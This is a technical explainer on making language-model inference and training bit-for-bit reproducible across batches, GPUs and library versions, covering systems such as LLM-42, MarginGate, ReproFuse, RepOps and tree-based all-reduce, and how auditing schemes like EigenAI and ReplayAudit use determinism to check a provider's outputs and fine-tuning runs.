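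LLM-42 reports performance only for Llama 3.1 8B. In its offline test on chats, with 64-token windows, recomputed tokens made up 0.32% of the total, which implies about one wrong proposal in 10,000. The paper attributes such low figures to steady batch sizes, since all requests were waiting from the start. A large, steady batch may use kernels that happen to add in the same order as the checking pass. When requests arrived over time, recomputation for the same model was typically above 6%. The rollback ratio therefore depends on the traffic as well as the model.

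With 256 active requests and a 64-token window, an average of four requests become ready for checking after every decode step. Checking has less of an efficiency advantage at this load than on a server with few requests, because each decode step already spreads the reading of the weights over many tokens.

SGLang's deterministic mode, which LLM-42 competes with, has changed the most since LLM-42's own tests. When Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang, its throughput stayed about the same, at 0.987 times the original, but the deterministic mode had become 1.76 times as fast. In the original tests, LLM-42 reached 94% of that mode's throughput on chats with every request deterministic. Dividing 94% by 1.76 gives 53%, close to the 54% that Xin and colleagues measured on the newer version.

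The next table shows LLM-42's throughput loss compared with ordinary SGLang for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, with all requests waiting at the start. The losses are calculated from the ratios that Xin and colleagues published.

| Share of requests that are deterministic | Loss on chats | Loss on scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 2% |
| 5% | 21% | 3% |
| 10% | 29% | 4% |
| 20% | 34% | 4% |
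| 50% | 44% | 10% |
| 100% | 55% | 22% |

SGLang's deterministic mode makes every request deterministic and loses 17% on chats and 14% on papers. LLM-42 is therefore the better choice on chats only if fewer than about one request in twenty needs determinism, but on papers it is better even when half the requests need it. The papers average about 7,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, so there is little generated text to check for each prompt. Chats have much shorter prompts, and LLM-42 processes them one at a time, which probably adds to the loss.

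Response times show a similar pattern. With 12 to 18 chat requests arriving per second, LLM-42's median response time was roughly 20% to 25% higher than ordinary SGLang's when 2% of requests were deterministic. It was 30% to 60% higher when 20% were deterministic, about as slow as SGLang's deterministic mode, and more than four times as high as ordinary SGLang's when all were.

Xin and colleagues have a stake in this comparison because their own system, Detent, competes with LLM-42. On chats, Detent with every request deterministic is faster than LLM-42 with only 2% deterministic. On papers, LLM-42 has slightly higher throughput when at most 20% of requests need determinism. However, their version of LLM-42 came within 1.1% of the official one in the online tests they repeated. They also found no changed tokens in 87,916 comparisons of LLM-42's deterministic requests, which is consistent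 with its guarantee.

### MarginGate: check only the near-ties

Most of the tokens LLM-42 checks would have been the same at any batch size. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often a larger batch changes a token when the preceding text is the same. Across five models and three sets of maths and programming problems, it happened at 0.3% to 1.3% of positions. For Llama 3.1 8B the rate was 0.32% to 0.51%, close to the 0.43% rate consistent with LLM-42's recomputation at a window of 32.

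MarginGate uses the margin between the two highest logits to decide which tokens to check. The server accepts the token from ordinary decoding if the margin is at least a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise recomputes the step with a deterministic pass. If the recomputed token differs, the server uses it and replaces the keys and values at that one position.

If a change of batch moves each logit by at most $\varepsilon$, it can change the margin between two tokens by at most $2\varepsilon$, so a top token that leads by more than $2\varepsilon$ stays on top. But nobody knows the most a logit can actually move, so Chu and colleagues estimated it from sample prompts to get a range of thresholds. They then chose the smallest threshold they tried at which every answer to a set of maths problems matched the reference. The table shows the results with a batch of eight on an A6000 GPU. LLM-42 used a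 64-token window, and the added time is relative to ordinary decoding.

| Model | Threshold $\tau$ | Tokens checked | Added time, MarginGate | Added time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 4.90% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 18.56% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4 | 15.05% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 29.15% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.50% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

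MarginGate reduces throughput by 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 39% for LLM-42. For the last model, MarginGate is slower than LLM-42 although it checks only half of the tokens, partly because the prototype can't overwrite a single cache position and has to go back and decode again after each correction. Its advantage also shrinks in larger batches. With 64 requests, its overhead for Llama 3.1 8B was 73.6%, compared with 106.5% for LLM-42.

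#### Is the guarantee as strong?

LLM-42 checks every token it generates for a deterministic request, so a wrong token can't reach the user if the kernels behave as assumed. MarginGate skips some positions, and a single change it misses there can alter the rest of the answer.

Ruling out mismatched answers can take a larger threshold than the sampled logit shifts suggest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest shift in the sample was 0.91, which suggests that a threshold of 1.81 would be safe. Yet only 98.3% of answers matched at a threshold of 2, and reaching 100% took a threshold of 4. At a margin of 4, the leading token is 55 times as likely as the runner-up. The last model in the table needed a threshold of 16, about twice what its sample suggested. At that margin, the leading token is nearly nine million times as likely as the runner-up.

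A 100% match rate on a test set doesn't rule out failures. The published match rates are all multiples of 1/120, so each test probably covered about 120 answers. Even if those answers were independent, 120 matches out of 120 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%. Chu and colleagues kept the same thresholds for three other datasets, but they tabulated running times for those, not match rates. The method also covers only temperature 0.

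MarginGate also keeps the keys and values from ordinary decoding at every position it doesn't correct, so they still depend on the batch. Chu and colleagues found that these differences stay small and don't build up before a token changes, which is why correcting one position is usually enough to keep the text the same. But the logits can still vary with the batch, so two runs can produce the same text with different probabilities. An auditor who compares hashes of the probabilities would then see a mismatch.

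## Does a deterministic run repeat on another GPU, another number of GPUs or a new library version?

A deterministic run generally does not repeat after any of these changes. A deterministic mode or a batch-invariant kernel fixes the order of addition only for one GPU model and one set of software. PyTorch does not guarantee the same results across releases or platforms, and NVIDIA does not guarantee them for cuBLAS and cuDNN across versions or GPU architectures. Thinking Machines notes that even a matrix multiplication that repeats exactly is not "hardware/software version invariant", so another GPU or PyTorch version may return a different value. The guarantee that Zhao and colleagues prove for CoRun does not cover other hardware, kernel versions or "tensor-parallel degrees", meaning different numbers of GPUs sharing each layer of the model.

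### Why another machine gives different bits

The most common reason results change on another GPU is that the library picks a different kernel. cuBLAS contains many kernels for the same multiplication and chooses among them by the shape of the matrices and the GPU. For example, an output of 1,024 by 2,048 numbers divides into 128 tiles of 128 by 128. An H100 with 132 SMs can process them all at once. An A100 has 108 SMs, so 20 tiles would have to wait for a second round, and the library may use smaller tiles or split the sums instead. The kernel can differ even between two H100s, because NVIDIA also sells a version with 114 SMs.

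*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compares matrix multiplication on an A100, an H100 and an L40S, a GPU from the generation between the other two, using identical 32-bit inputs in seven shapes. With cuBLAS, no shape gave the same bits on all three GPUs. Results differed between the A100 and L40S for all seven shapes, between the H100 and L40S for five, and between the A100 and H100 for four. In each mismatch, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, but by no more than five millionths of the output's scale.

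Autotuning makes agreement even less likely. When the same researchers ran the same search over the same candidate kernels on each of the three GPUs, the results matched across all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the configuration chosen for one of the nine shapes.

A library update can also change the result on an unchanged machine. A new release may contain new kernels, different tile sizes or a new rule for when to split a sum, and a developer who makes such a change for speed has no reason to mention it in the release notes.

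#### Tensor cores

Two GPUs can give different results even when they run the same kernel with the same tiles. The IEEE standard fixes the result of each ordinary addition, but NVIDIA doesn't publish how its tensor cores round when they sum a block of products. Badash, Boneh and colleagues worked out the rounding by experiment in *Hawkeye* (2026).

To find the order in which a tensor core adds numbers, researchers gave it 16 products to add to a running total. They put huge numbers that cancel out in some of the places and tiny numbers in the rest, then repeated the sum with zeros in place of the huge numbers. If the two results match to the last bit, the hardware must add the huge numbers to each other before adding the tiny ones. Otherwise, the tiny numbers would have disappeared when added to the huge ones.

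Tensor cores in the A100's generation, Ampere, add the first eight products to the running total, then add the other eight. Those in the H100's generation, Hopper, add all 16 products to the total in one step and keep one more binary digit during the addition. Both generations cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

Suppose the first product is 65,504, the second is −65,504, the ninth is 0.0005 and the rest are zero. Ampere's first step gives zero, so the second step keeps the 0.0005. Hopper aligns all the products to 65,504 at once, and 0.0005 is too small to affect the sum. Badash and colleagues' description implies that the A100 would return 0.0005 and the H100 would return 0.

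Their opening example is harder to explain. The exact value of 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001 is 0.002, and they report 0.0020 from an A100 but 0 from an L40S. Yet they later found that the tensor cores of these two generations add in the same way. The software may have used different kernels on the two GPUs.

#### Compilers and number formats

A compiler can also change the rounding. Processors can compute *a* × *b* + *c* as two operations with two roundings, or as one fused multiply-add with a single rounding. With three significant digits, computing 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 in two operations rounds the product, 1.0201, to 1.02 and gives 0. The fused version subtracts before it rounds and gives 0.0001. Donaghy and colleagues point out that compilers fuse wherever it seems useful and choose differently for different hardware.

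A program may not use the number format its programmer asked for. Recent NVIDIA GPUs usually run 32-bit multiplications on tensor cores in a format called TF32, which shortens each input to about the precision of a 16-bit number. PyTorch's switch to prevent this doesn't affect kernels written in Triton, where the programmer must turn TF32 off for each operation.

### How much the answers change

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how hardware and batch size affect whole answers. Their paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, is the published version of *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* The researchers ran four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on five sets of maths and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Each model answered every problem in 12 set-ups,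 which combined two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

The table shows the results for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The first three columns of figures give the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for bfloat16, FP16 (a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision than bfloat16) and 32-bit FP32. The last column gives the average standard deviation of answer length.

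| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length in tokens, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The paper's abstract understates the first figure by calling it "up to 9% variation in accuracy". If 12 scores have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17.5 points apart. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the gap was at least 20 points, or six problems. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, because gains and losses on individual problems mostly cancel out.

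This model's 12 answers to an AIME problem agreed on average for only the first 46 tokens in bfloat16, compared with 430 in FP16. Drawing tokens at random doesn't remove the problem either. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 random answers per problem, the model's AIME score still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. Averaging 64 answers per problem reduced this to 0.4.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the GPU model, since batch size and the number of GPUs also changed, and ordinary kernels would have given varying answers even on a single GPU. The researchers who compared cuBLAS on three GPUs ran a cleaner test. They ran three language models on four problem sets, using one GPU at a time, the same software and a maximum batch size of 32. Depending on the language model and problem set, 31% to 100% of problems got different text on at least one pair of GPU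 models. Repeating a run on the same GPU changed at most 25% of answers. The effect of the GPU model is clearest for two of the language models on AIME'24, where repeats on one GPU never changed an answer but all 30 problems got different text on different GPUs.

The same researchers nearly blamed the hardware for differences caused by the date in the prompt. Llama 3.2's prompt template contains the current date, so a test that runs past midnight gives the model different prompts. This alone made up to 37.6% of problems appear to depend on the GPU. An auditor who repeats a run a month later would also give the model different prompts, even on the provider's own machine.

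### Higher precision makes differences rarer

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for repeating temperature-0 results. Its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller than bfloat16's, so they rarely change which of two tokens has the higher score. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each layer to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and its output text differed across the set-ups on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

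This is enough for comparing test scores but not for comparing hashes. In FP32, the standard deviation of accuracy was below one point on every set of problems, but the models' output still varied. On the hardest programming problems, 24% of one reasoning model's answers and 30% of the other's differed somewhere among the 12 set-ups. For the 500 maths problems, the paper gives two figures for the same model, 2.2% in the text and 5.8% in a table.

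*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* explains why extra precision never quite solves the problem. The researchers recorded the margin between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions. For small margins $x$, the share of positions with a margin below $x$ was roughly proportional to $x$:

$$P(\text{margin} \le x) \approx \rho x, \qquad \rho \approx 0.06 \text{ to } 0.17.$$

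If changing the GPU typically shifts the margin by $\delta$, in either direction, about $\rho\delta/2$ of tokens change. Making the arithmetic ten times as precise cuts both $\delta$ and the share of changed tokens by a factor of ten, but some margins will always be smaller than $\delta$. In bfloat16, the median shift between GPU models was 0.063. With $\rho = 0.1$, about 3 tokens in 1,000 change, so a 1,000-token answer has a 96% chance of changing somewhere. With LayerCast, the shift was about 0.00002 to 0.00004, and the same calculation gives a 0.1% to 0.2% chance.

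The paper's own method, ReproFuse, removes this cause in part of the model. Its matrix-multiplication kernels do all their sums with fused multiply-adds on the GPU's ordinary cores, where the IEEE standard fixes every result, rather than on tensor cores. They never autotune, and the number of parts in a split sum depends only on the length of the sum. ReproFuse always gave the same bits on all three GPUs for the seven shapes where cuBLAS never did.

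| Method | Problems with different text on different GPU models | Median shift in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bfloat16 | 31–100% | 0.063 |
| LayerCast | 0–0.51% | 0.00002–0.00004 |
| ReproFuse | 0–0.08% | 0–0.000008 |

The 0.08% is a single maths problem, in which two tokens were exactly tied on the H100 but not on the other GPUs. ReproFuse traces the difference to the attention kernel in the first layer, which it had not replaced. The A100 and L40S gave identical logit margins at 98.4% of positions, but matched the H100 at only 9.6%. An auditor who compared hashes of the logits would therefore see a mismatch between an A100 and an H100, even though the text almost always agreed.

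ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads 16-bit weights from memory and widens them inside the kernel. Avoiding tensor cores still wastes much of an expensive GPU. On most layers the L40S was faster than the H100, whose main advantage over cheaper chips is its tensor cores.

### Sums across several GPUs

Large models need several GPUs, and the number of GPUs is one more thing that can change the bits. The usual arrangement within one server is tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix among the GPUs. Some layers can split it by columns, so that each GPU computes different output numbers in full. Others have to split it by rows, and each GPU then holds only a part of every sum. With $C$ GPUs, the output is

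$$XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i W_i,$$

where GPU $i$ computes $X_i W_i$ and an all-reduce adds the $C$ results. A standard language model does this twice in every layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward network.

NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, often performs the all-reduce in a ring, with as many segments of data as there are GPUs. Each segment's sum starts at a different GPU, so the order of addition differs between segments. Suppose four GPUs hold 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and each addition rounds to three significant digits:

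| Sum starts at | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | 100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 100 |
| GPU 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 100 | 101 |
| GPU 3 | 0.4, 0.4, 100, 0.4 | 101 |
| GPU 4 | 0.4, 100, 0.4, 0.4 | 100 |

A request's segment depends on its position in the data. The second row belongs to the first segment in a batch of eight rows, but to the second segment in a batch of four. A ring can therefore make a request's result depend on batch size even when the kernels are batch-invariant. With only two GPUs there is a single addition, so the starting point doesn't matter.

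A tree avoids this by adding every segment in the same pairs, whatever its position. Another solution is to let the switch chip that connects the GPUs do the adding, a feature NVIDIA calls NVLink SHARP. According to Thinking Machines, the switch's sums are deterministic on Blackwell GPUs, and on Hopper GPUs with CUDA 12.8 or later.

Neither solution is enough when the number of GPUs changes, because each GPU adds up its own share before the all-reduce begins. Suppose the result is rounded after each addition. A single GPU that adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100. If two GPUs hold two numbers each, they compute (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) and get 101.

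#### One tree for any number of GPUs

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this by using the same tree inside each GPU and between GPUs. They call the method Tree-Based Invariant Kernels. Suppose a sum consists of eight blocks of products, $k_1$ to $k_8$. The method always computes

$$\big((k_1+k_2)+(k_3+k_4)\big)+\big((k_5+k_6)+(k_7+k_8)\big).$$

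One GPU can do all the additions alone. With two GPUs, each computes one of the large brackets and the all-reduce does the final addition. With four, each adds one pair and the all-reduce does the remaining additions. The additions and their order are the same whenever the number of GPUs is a power of two. Zhang and colleagues had to write their own all-reduce because NCCL's tree works only between servers and uses a chain within each one.

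The tests covered four language models with three batch sizes on one, two, four and eight GPUs, except that the largest model was not run on a single GPU. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary software gave 12 different answers to each AIME problem, one per set-up. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to an average of 7.87, and adding the tree kernels reduced it to one. Batch-invariant kernels alone kept answers the same across batch sizes on one or two GPUs but not on four or eight, as one would expect from a ring. The tests ran on two GPU models, but the paper counts answers separately for each GPU model, so the results don't show that the two agree.

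On four H20 GPUs, Qwen3-8B took 22% to 63% longer with the complete method than with ordinary software, which reduced throughput by 18% to 39%. Batch invariance added 10 to 33 percentage points of that time, and the trees added another 5 to 30. Most of the trees' share came from matrix multiplication. Its kernel must store a partial sum for each level of the tree, and it reached only 63% of cuBLAS's speed on large batches. Zhang and colleagues describe both the multiplication and the all-reduce as unoptimised, so better code should reduce the slowdown.

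In reinforcement learning, the method also lets a sampler on four GPUs exactly match a trainer that keeps each layer's computation on a single GPU. In a small training run, Qwen3-1.7B solved 73% of test problems with the tree kernels, 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary kernels. The test had only 64 problems, so the first two results differ by about three problems.

### Open-1B: the same bits on any supported machine

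Donaghy and colleagues went much further. Open-1B trained on 48 H100s in six servers, and an auditor can replay any step of that training on a single NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary x86 or ARM processor, or an Apple chip, and get the same bits. The arithmetic comes from RepOps, a library that applies one convention wherever machines would otherwise differ:

| What differs between machines | What RepOps does |
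|---|---|
| Order of addition | Uses one fixed order on all hardware |
| Rounding of *a* × *b* + *c* | Always rounds twice, never fuses |
| Numbers extremely close to zero, which Apple GPUs turn into zero and others keep | Always turns them into zero |
| Division by a whole number, which NVIDIA GPUs replace with multiplication by a rounded reciprocal | Always multiplies by the reciprocal |
| Random numbers drawn from the same seed | Computes each number from the seed and its position |

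The division rule matters because dividing by a number and multiplying by its rounded reciprocal can give different results. With three significant digits, 200 divided by 3 is 66.7, but 200 times 0.333 is 66.6. Several of these choices, including the rule for tiny numbers, require every machine to compute the way the least capable one does.

Open-1B handles a change in the number of GPUs differently from the tree kernels. A replay on one device does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn and adds their gradients in the cluster's original order. That order has to be simple enough to reproduce, and NCCL's depends on the number of GPUs and how they are connected, so Donaghy and colleagues replaced it. Within a server, the eight GPUs exchange their gradients without adding anything, and each GPU then sums the eight contributions for its own part of the gradients in a fixed order. The servers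 then combine their sums in pairs. The order of the training texts doesn't depend on the number of GPUs either, because one seed determines a single sequence of texts for the whole run.

#### What it costs

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary compiled PyTorch on the same model and data. They measured RepOps in bfloat16 and in the format they used for the actual run, in which most multiplications use 8-bit integers (int8). The speeds in the table are in thousands of tokens per second and exclude the time spent computing audit hashes. The last column compares the time of the all-reduce between servers with NCCL's.

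| Servers | PyTorch, bfloat16 | RepOps, bfloat16 | RepOps, int8 | PyTorch's lead over bfloat16 | PyTorch's lead over int8 | All-reduce time relative to NCCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 12.2× | 6.8× | – |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 11.4× | 6.5× | 1.13 |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 10.1× | 5.8× | 1.59 |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 8.8× | 5.2× | 3.54 |

On one server, throughput is 92% lower in bfloat16 and 85% lower in int8. The bfloat16 comparison is fairer because both sides use the same number format. Moving to int8 also changed the model, and its final training loss (the measure of prediction error) differed from the PyTorch version's by about 0.2.

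PyTorch's speed advantage over RepOps shrinks with more servers because the servers had a slow network, and network delays took up a larger share of PyTorch's much shorter steps. RepOps itself does not become more efficient.

The all-reduce takes much longer on six servers because the method works in pairs. Two or four servers pair up evenly, but six leave a remainder that needs extra rounds of communication. Each round also sends all the data, while a ring sends only a segment at a time. Still, the sum between servers took 2.6 seconds of a training step of about 22 seconds. The kernels must be the main cause of the gaps in the table, because the largest gap is on a single server, where there is no such sum.

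#### How much of the gap better code could close

Better code would probably not narrow the gap between RepOps and PyTorch by much in bfloat16. Badash and colleagues say tensor cores are at least ten times as fast as ordinary cores. RepOps rounds after every multiplication, which suggests that it does its floating-point work on ordinary cores. The rounding also turns one fused instruction into two. If so, RepOps can't exceed about 5% of the tensor cores' peak speed. It reached 3.3%, and PyTorch reached 40.5%. Even if RepOps reached its limit, PyTorch would still be about eight times as fast.

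ReproFuse supports this explanation. During prompt processing, its multiplication kernel fixes the order of addition and still runs at about 85% of the speed of cuBLAS in the same 32-bit arithmetic. Fixing the order therefore causes little of the slowdown, and most comes from giving up the tensor cores.

There should be more room for improvement in int8. Integer sums are exact, so tensor cores of every generation give the same result and RepOps can use them. Yet RepOps ran only 1.8 times as fast in int8 as in bfloat16, partly because the final layer, which holds about a fifth of the weights used in multiplications, and attention's backward pass stay in bfloat16. But int8 tensor cores are at least as fast as bfloat16 ones, so unfinished kernels may well explain a large part of the remaining factor of 6.8.

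Much of the slowdown also depends on how many kinds of machine must produce the same result. If the auditor has the same GPU model as the provider, the computation can still use tensor cores and loses far less speed, as the tree kernels show.

### Imitating the GPU on a processor

Badash and colleagues wrote CPU programs that exactly reproduce how each GPU generation's tensor cores add and round. The provider can therefore run its usual fast kernels with no slowdown, but the auditor needs to know which GPU the provider used.

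The imitation matched the hardware to the last bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, and also in tests with 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. It covers FP16, bfloat16 and an 8-bit floating-point format on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. A CPU is much slower than a GPU at this work, but Badash and colleagues argue that an auditor can tolerate this because each computation only has to be checked once.

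Hawkeye can't yet check a language model's answer. Badash and colleagues tested it against simple kernels they wrote themselves, but a library such as cuBLAS splits long sums in ways the auditor would also have to know. Attention needs further reverse engineering, and they leave building the imitation into a complete model to future work.

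## What can an auditor check with deterministic kernels, and who pays for it?

An auditor who re-runs a computation needs the provider's records as much as deterministic kernels, because one missing setting can make an honestly computed result look false. The table combines the fields of an EigenAI request, the training state that *ReplayAudit* saves and the settings that can change the order of addition.

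| What the provider records | Details that are easy to miss |
|---|---|
| Weights | The number format, and any scales for compressed weights |
| Inputs | Documents and tool results in the prompt, and the date if a template adds it |
| Random choices | The seed, the temperature and other sampling settings |
| Training state | The optimizer's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data |
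| Software | Versions of the driver, the libraries and the serving or training program |
| Kernel choices | Autotuning results, split sizes, environment variables |
| GPU model | Variants sold under one name, such as H100s with 114 and 132 SMs |
| Parallel layout | The number of GPUs, how they divide the model and how they add their results |
| Batch | The size at every step, unless the kernels are batch-invariant |

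Resuming training requires the optimizer's state as well as the weights. The usual optimizer keeps two running averages for every trained weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to compute the next update. In *ReplayAudit*'s tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, a complete checkpoint takes 61 MB because the provider trains a small LoRA adapter. If the provider trained all 7 billion weights in 32-bit numbers, each checkpoint would take about 84 GB.

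The parties should fix some of these items before the run. A provider who chooses the seed afterwards could try a thousand seeds and publish the most convenient answer, which would pass any replay. In EigenAI, the client therefore sets the seed in a signed request.

Some software now helps with this record-keeping. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes an "execution contract" for reinforcement learning, a list of details that affect rounding, such as the kernel, the number format of running totals and the order of addition. The software enforces this contract in both the trainer and the sampler. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names request scheduling, hash-based routing and batch composition as further sources of variation in reinforcement learning.

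### Replaying a single request

With batch-invariant kernels, the auditor can replay one request alone and needs no information about other users.

If prefill and decode also give the same bits, the auditor can check the answer without generating it again. The auditor feeds the prompt and the reported answer to the model together, as if both were a prompt, and gets the logits for every position in one pass. For each token in the answer, the auditor applies the recorded seed and sampling settings to the logits and checks that they select that token. Each match confirms the text used to generate the next token, so if every token matches, the model would have generated exactly this answer.

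Checking tokens in parallel saves a lot of work, because decode has to read the model's weights again for every token. According to Gond and colleagues, parallel checking is 10 to 100 times as efficient as decode. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the trainer and sampler agree bit for bit on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The auditor still has to test this agreement for each model, because vLLM's batch-invariant mode achieved it for Llama 3.1 8B but not for Gemma 3 4B.

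The papers on LLM-42 (Gond et al.) and CoRun (Zhao et al.) don't describe audits, so the requirements for these two systems are inferences from their designs.

For LLM-42, the auditor would process the prompt alone and then run the checking pass over the reported answer, one window at a time. The auditor would not need to repeat the provider's ordinary decoding, because the checking pass confirms or replaces every token and overwrites the stored keys and values. The auditor must know the window length and the number of requests per pass, but not what else the server was doing.

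For CoRun, the auditor would process the prompt alone and then repeat every decode step with the same number of rows, which was 256 in the published tests. If the auditor replayed only one answer, the other 255 rows would be padding. The auditor could avoid most of this waste by replaying up to 256 answers at once. The next table compares the work for a 1,000-token answer, counting the prompt as one pass.

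| Provider's software | Extra information the auditor needs | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernels | Batch size, and possibly other texts' lengths, at every step | 1,000 |
| CoRun | Number of rows | 1,000 |
| LLM-42 with a 64-token window | Window length and requests per pass | 17 |
| Batch-invariant kernels, prefill and decode agree | None | 1 |

### EigenAI: settling disputes by comparing bytes

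EigenAI, which Alves and colleagues described in early 2026, is meant for answers that trigger irreversible actions, such as making a trade or settling a bet. The client's signed request specifies the packaged software, the GPU architecture, the driver, the sampling settings and the seed. The operator runs the model, encrypts the request and the output, and publishes them with a signed receipt containing a hash of each.

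The result stays provisional for a fixed period, during which anyone can ask a few randomly chosen verifiers to repeat the computation, with no penalty for the operator. Anyone can also file a formal challenge. The system then selects a committee of verifiers, and those with larger deposits are more likely to be chosen. Each member re-runs the request inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. The members vote on whether their output matches the operator's byte for byte. If fewer than, say, two-thirds confirm the output, the operator loses a deposit and the majority's output replaces the disputed one.

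Suppose cheating once earns the operator $G$, the deposit is $S$ and the probability of a successful challenge is $\pi$. Cheating loses money on average if

$$(1-\pi)\,G - \pi S < 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \pi > \frac{G}{G+S}.$$

With a gain of $10 and a deposit of $990, cheating loses money once the chance of being caught exceeds 1%.

Honest verifiers can't disagree about the output of a deterministic computation, so one is enough to detect a false result, but punishing the operator still requires a vote. Under the two-thirds rule, dishonest verifiers with just over a third of the votes could take an honest operator's deposit. Alves and colleagues assume that honest participants hold at least two-thirds of the deposited money, but a small committee may by chance contain a larger share of dishonest ones.

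#### Tests and hardware restrictions

Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts for summaries, reasoning and code on two H100 machines. They hashed the prompt, logits and tokens together, and all hashes matched across 10,000 runs. The outputs also stayed the same when other programs competed for the GPU and when the batch size changed by up to 20%. That range is narrow (seven to nine requests for a typical batch of eight), so the result is weak evidence that outputs would stay the same on a server whose load rises from one request to hundreds.

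Changing the number of GPUs didn't alter the bits either. EigenAI builds on llama.cpp, which by default places whole layers on different GPUs, so the result probably wouldn't hold under tensor parallelism.

No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about 0.0000001. EigenAI therefore requires operators and verifiers to use the same GPU model, with a separate pool of verifiers for each architecture. It also fixes the CUDA and driver versions and forbids autotuning. During testing, faulty memory changed some results, so operators must switch on error-correcting memory. Without it, an honest operator could lose its deposit because of a hardware fault.

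### ReplayAudit: checking parts of a training run

*ReplayAudit*, from November 2026, deals with a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a model (train it further) on the client's data. The provider might skip updates or use the wrong learning rate and still deliver a plausible model.

At every training step, the provider hashes a record of the state before and after the step, the batch of data, the learning rate, the reported loss and the size of the weight update. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so the provider can't change a record later without changing all the records after it. In the tests, the provider also saved a complete checkpoint every five steps. The auditor draws the steps to check only after the provider has published the final hash. To check step 34, for example, the auditor loads the checkpoint from step 30, replays steps 31 to 34 and compares every result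 with its record.

The researchers considered integer arithmetic, which would give the same bits on different hardware, but found that numbers overflowed or fell outside the usable range. They chose bfloat16 with deterministic kernels on matching GPUs and software. Replay exactly reproduced all 2,100 tested steps, 900 each on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and 300 on Qwen2.5-14B. For the two smaller models, next-token accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary training.

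With texts of 512 tokens, deterministic kernels made training steps 9% to 13% longer for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The slowdown was much larger for longer texts, as these figures for the whole system show:

| Text length in tokens | Added time, 1.5B model | Throughput loss, 1.5B | Added time, 7B model | Throughput loss, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 18.4% | 16% | 13.4% | 12% |
| 1,024 | 37.6% | 27% | 25.9% | 21% |
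| 2,048 | 78.6% | 44% | 49.9% | 33% |

Hashing and saving records slowed the computation by less than 1% in every case, so the deterministic kernels cause almost all of the slowdown. The slowdown grows with text length, which suggests that attention is the cause. A faster deterministic attention kernel might remove much of it.

#### How many steps to check

If $k$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor picks $s$ steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

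$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}.$$

If five of 200 steps are false, an auditor who picks ten at random has a 23% chance of picking at least one false step. The auditor also checks the steps replayed on the way to each pick, which raises the chance of detection to about 55% for the positions in the test.

*ReplayAudit* tries to improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual losses or update sizes. When the provider had secretly multiplied the learning rate by four at five of 200 steps, the auditor needed 19 picks for a 90% chance of selecting at least one of those steps, compared with 74 under random selection. When the provider had skipped five updates, the auditor needed 92 picks in two runs and 33 in the third. The provider writes the reports that guide the selection, so a careful provider could make the false steps look normal. Random selection is safer against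 a provider who knows the rule.

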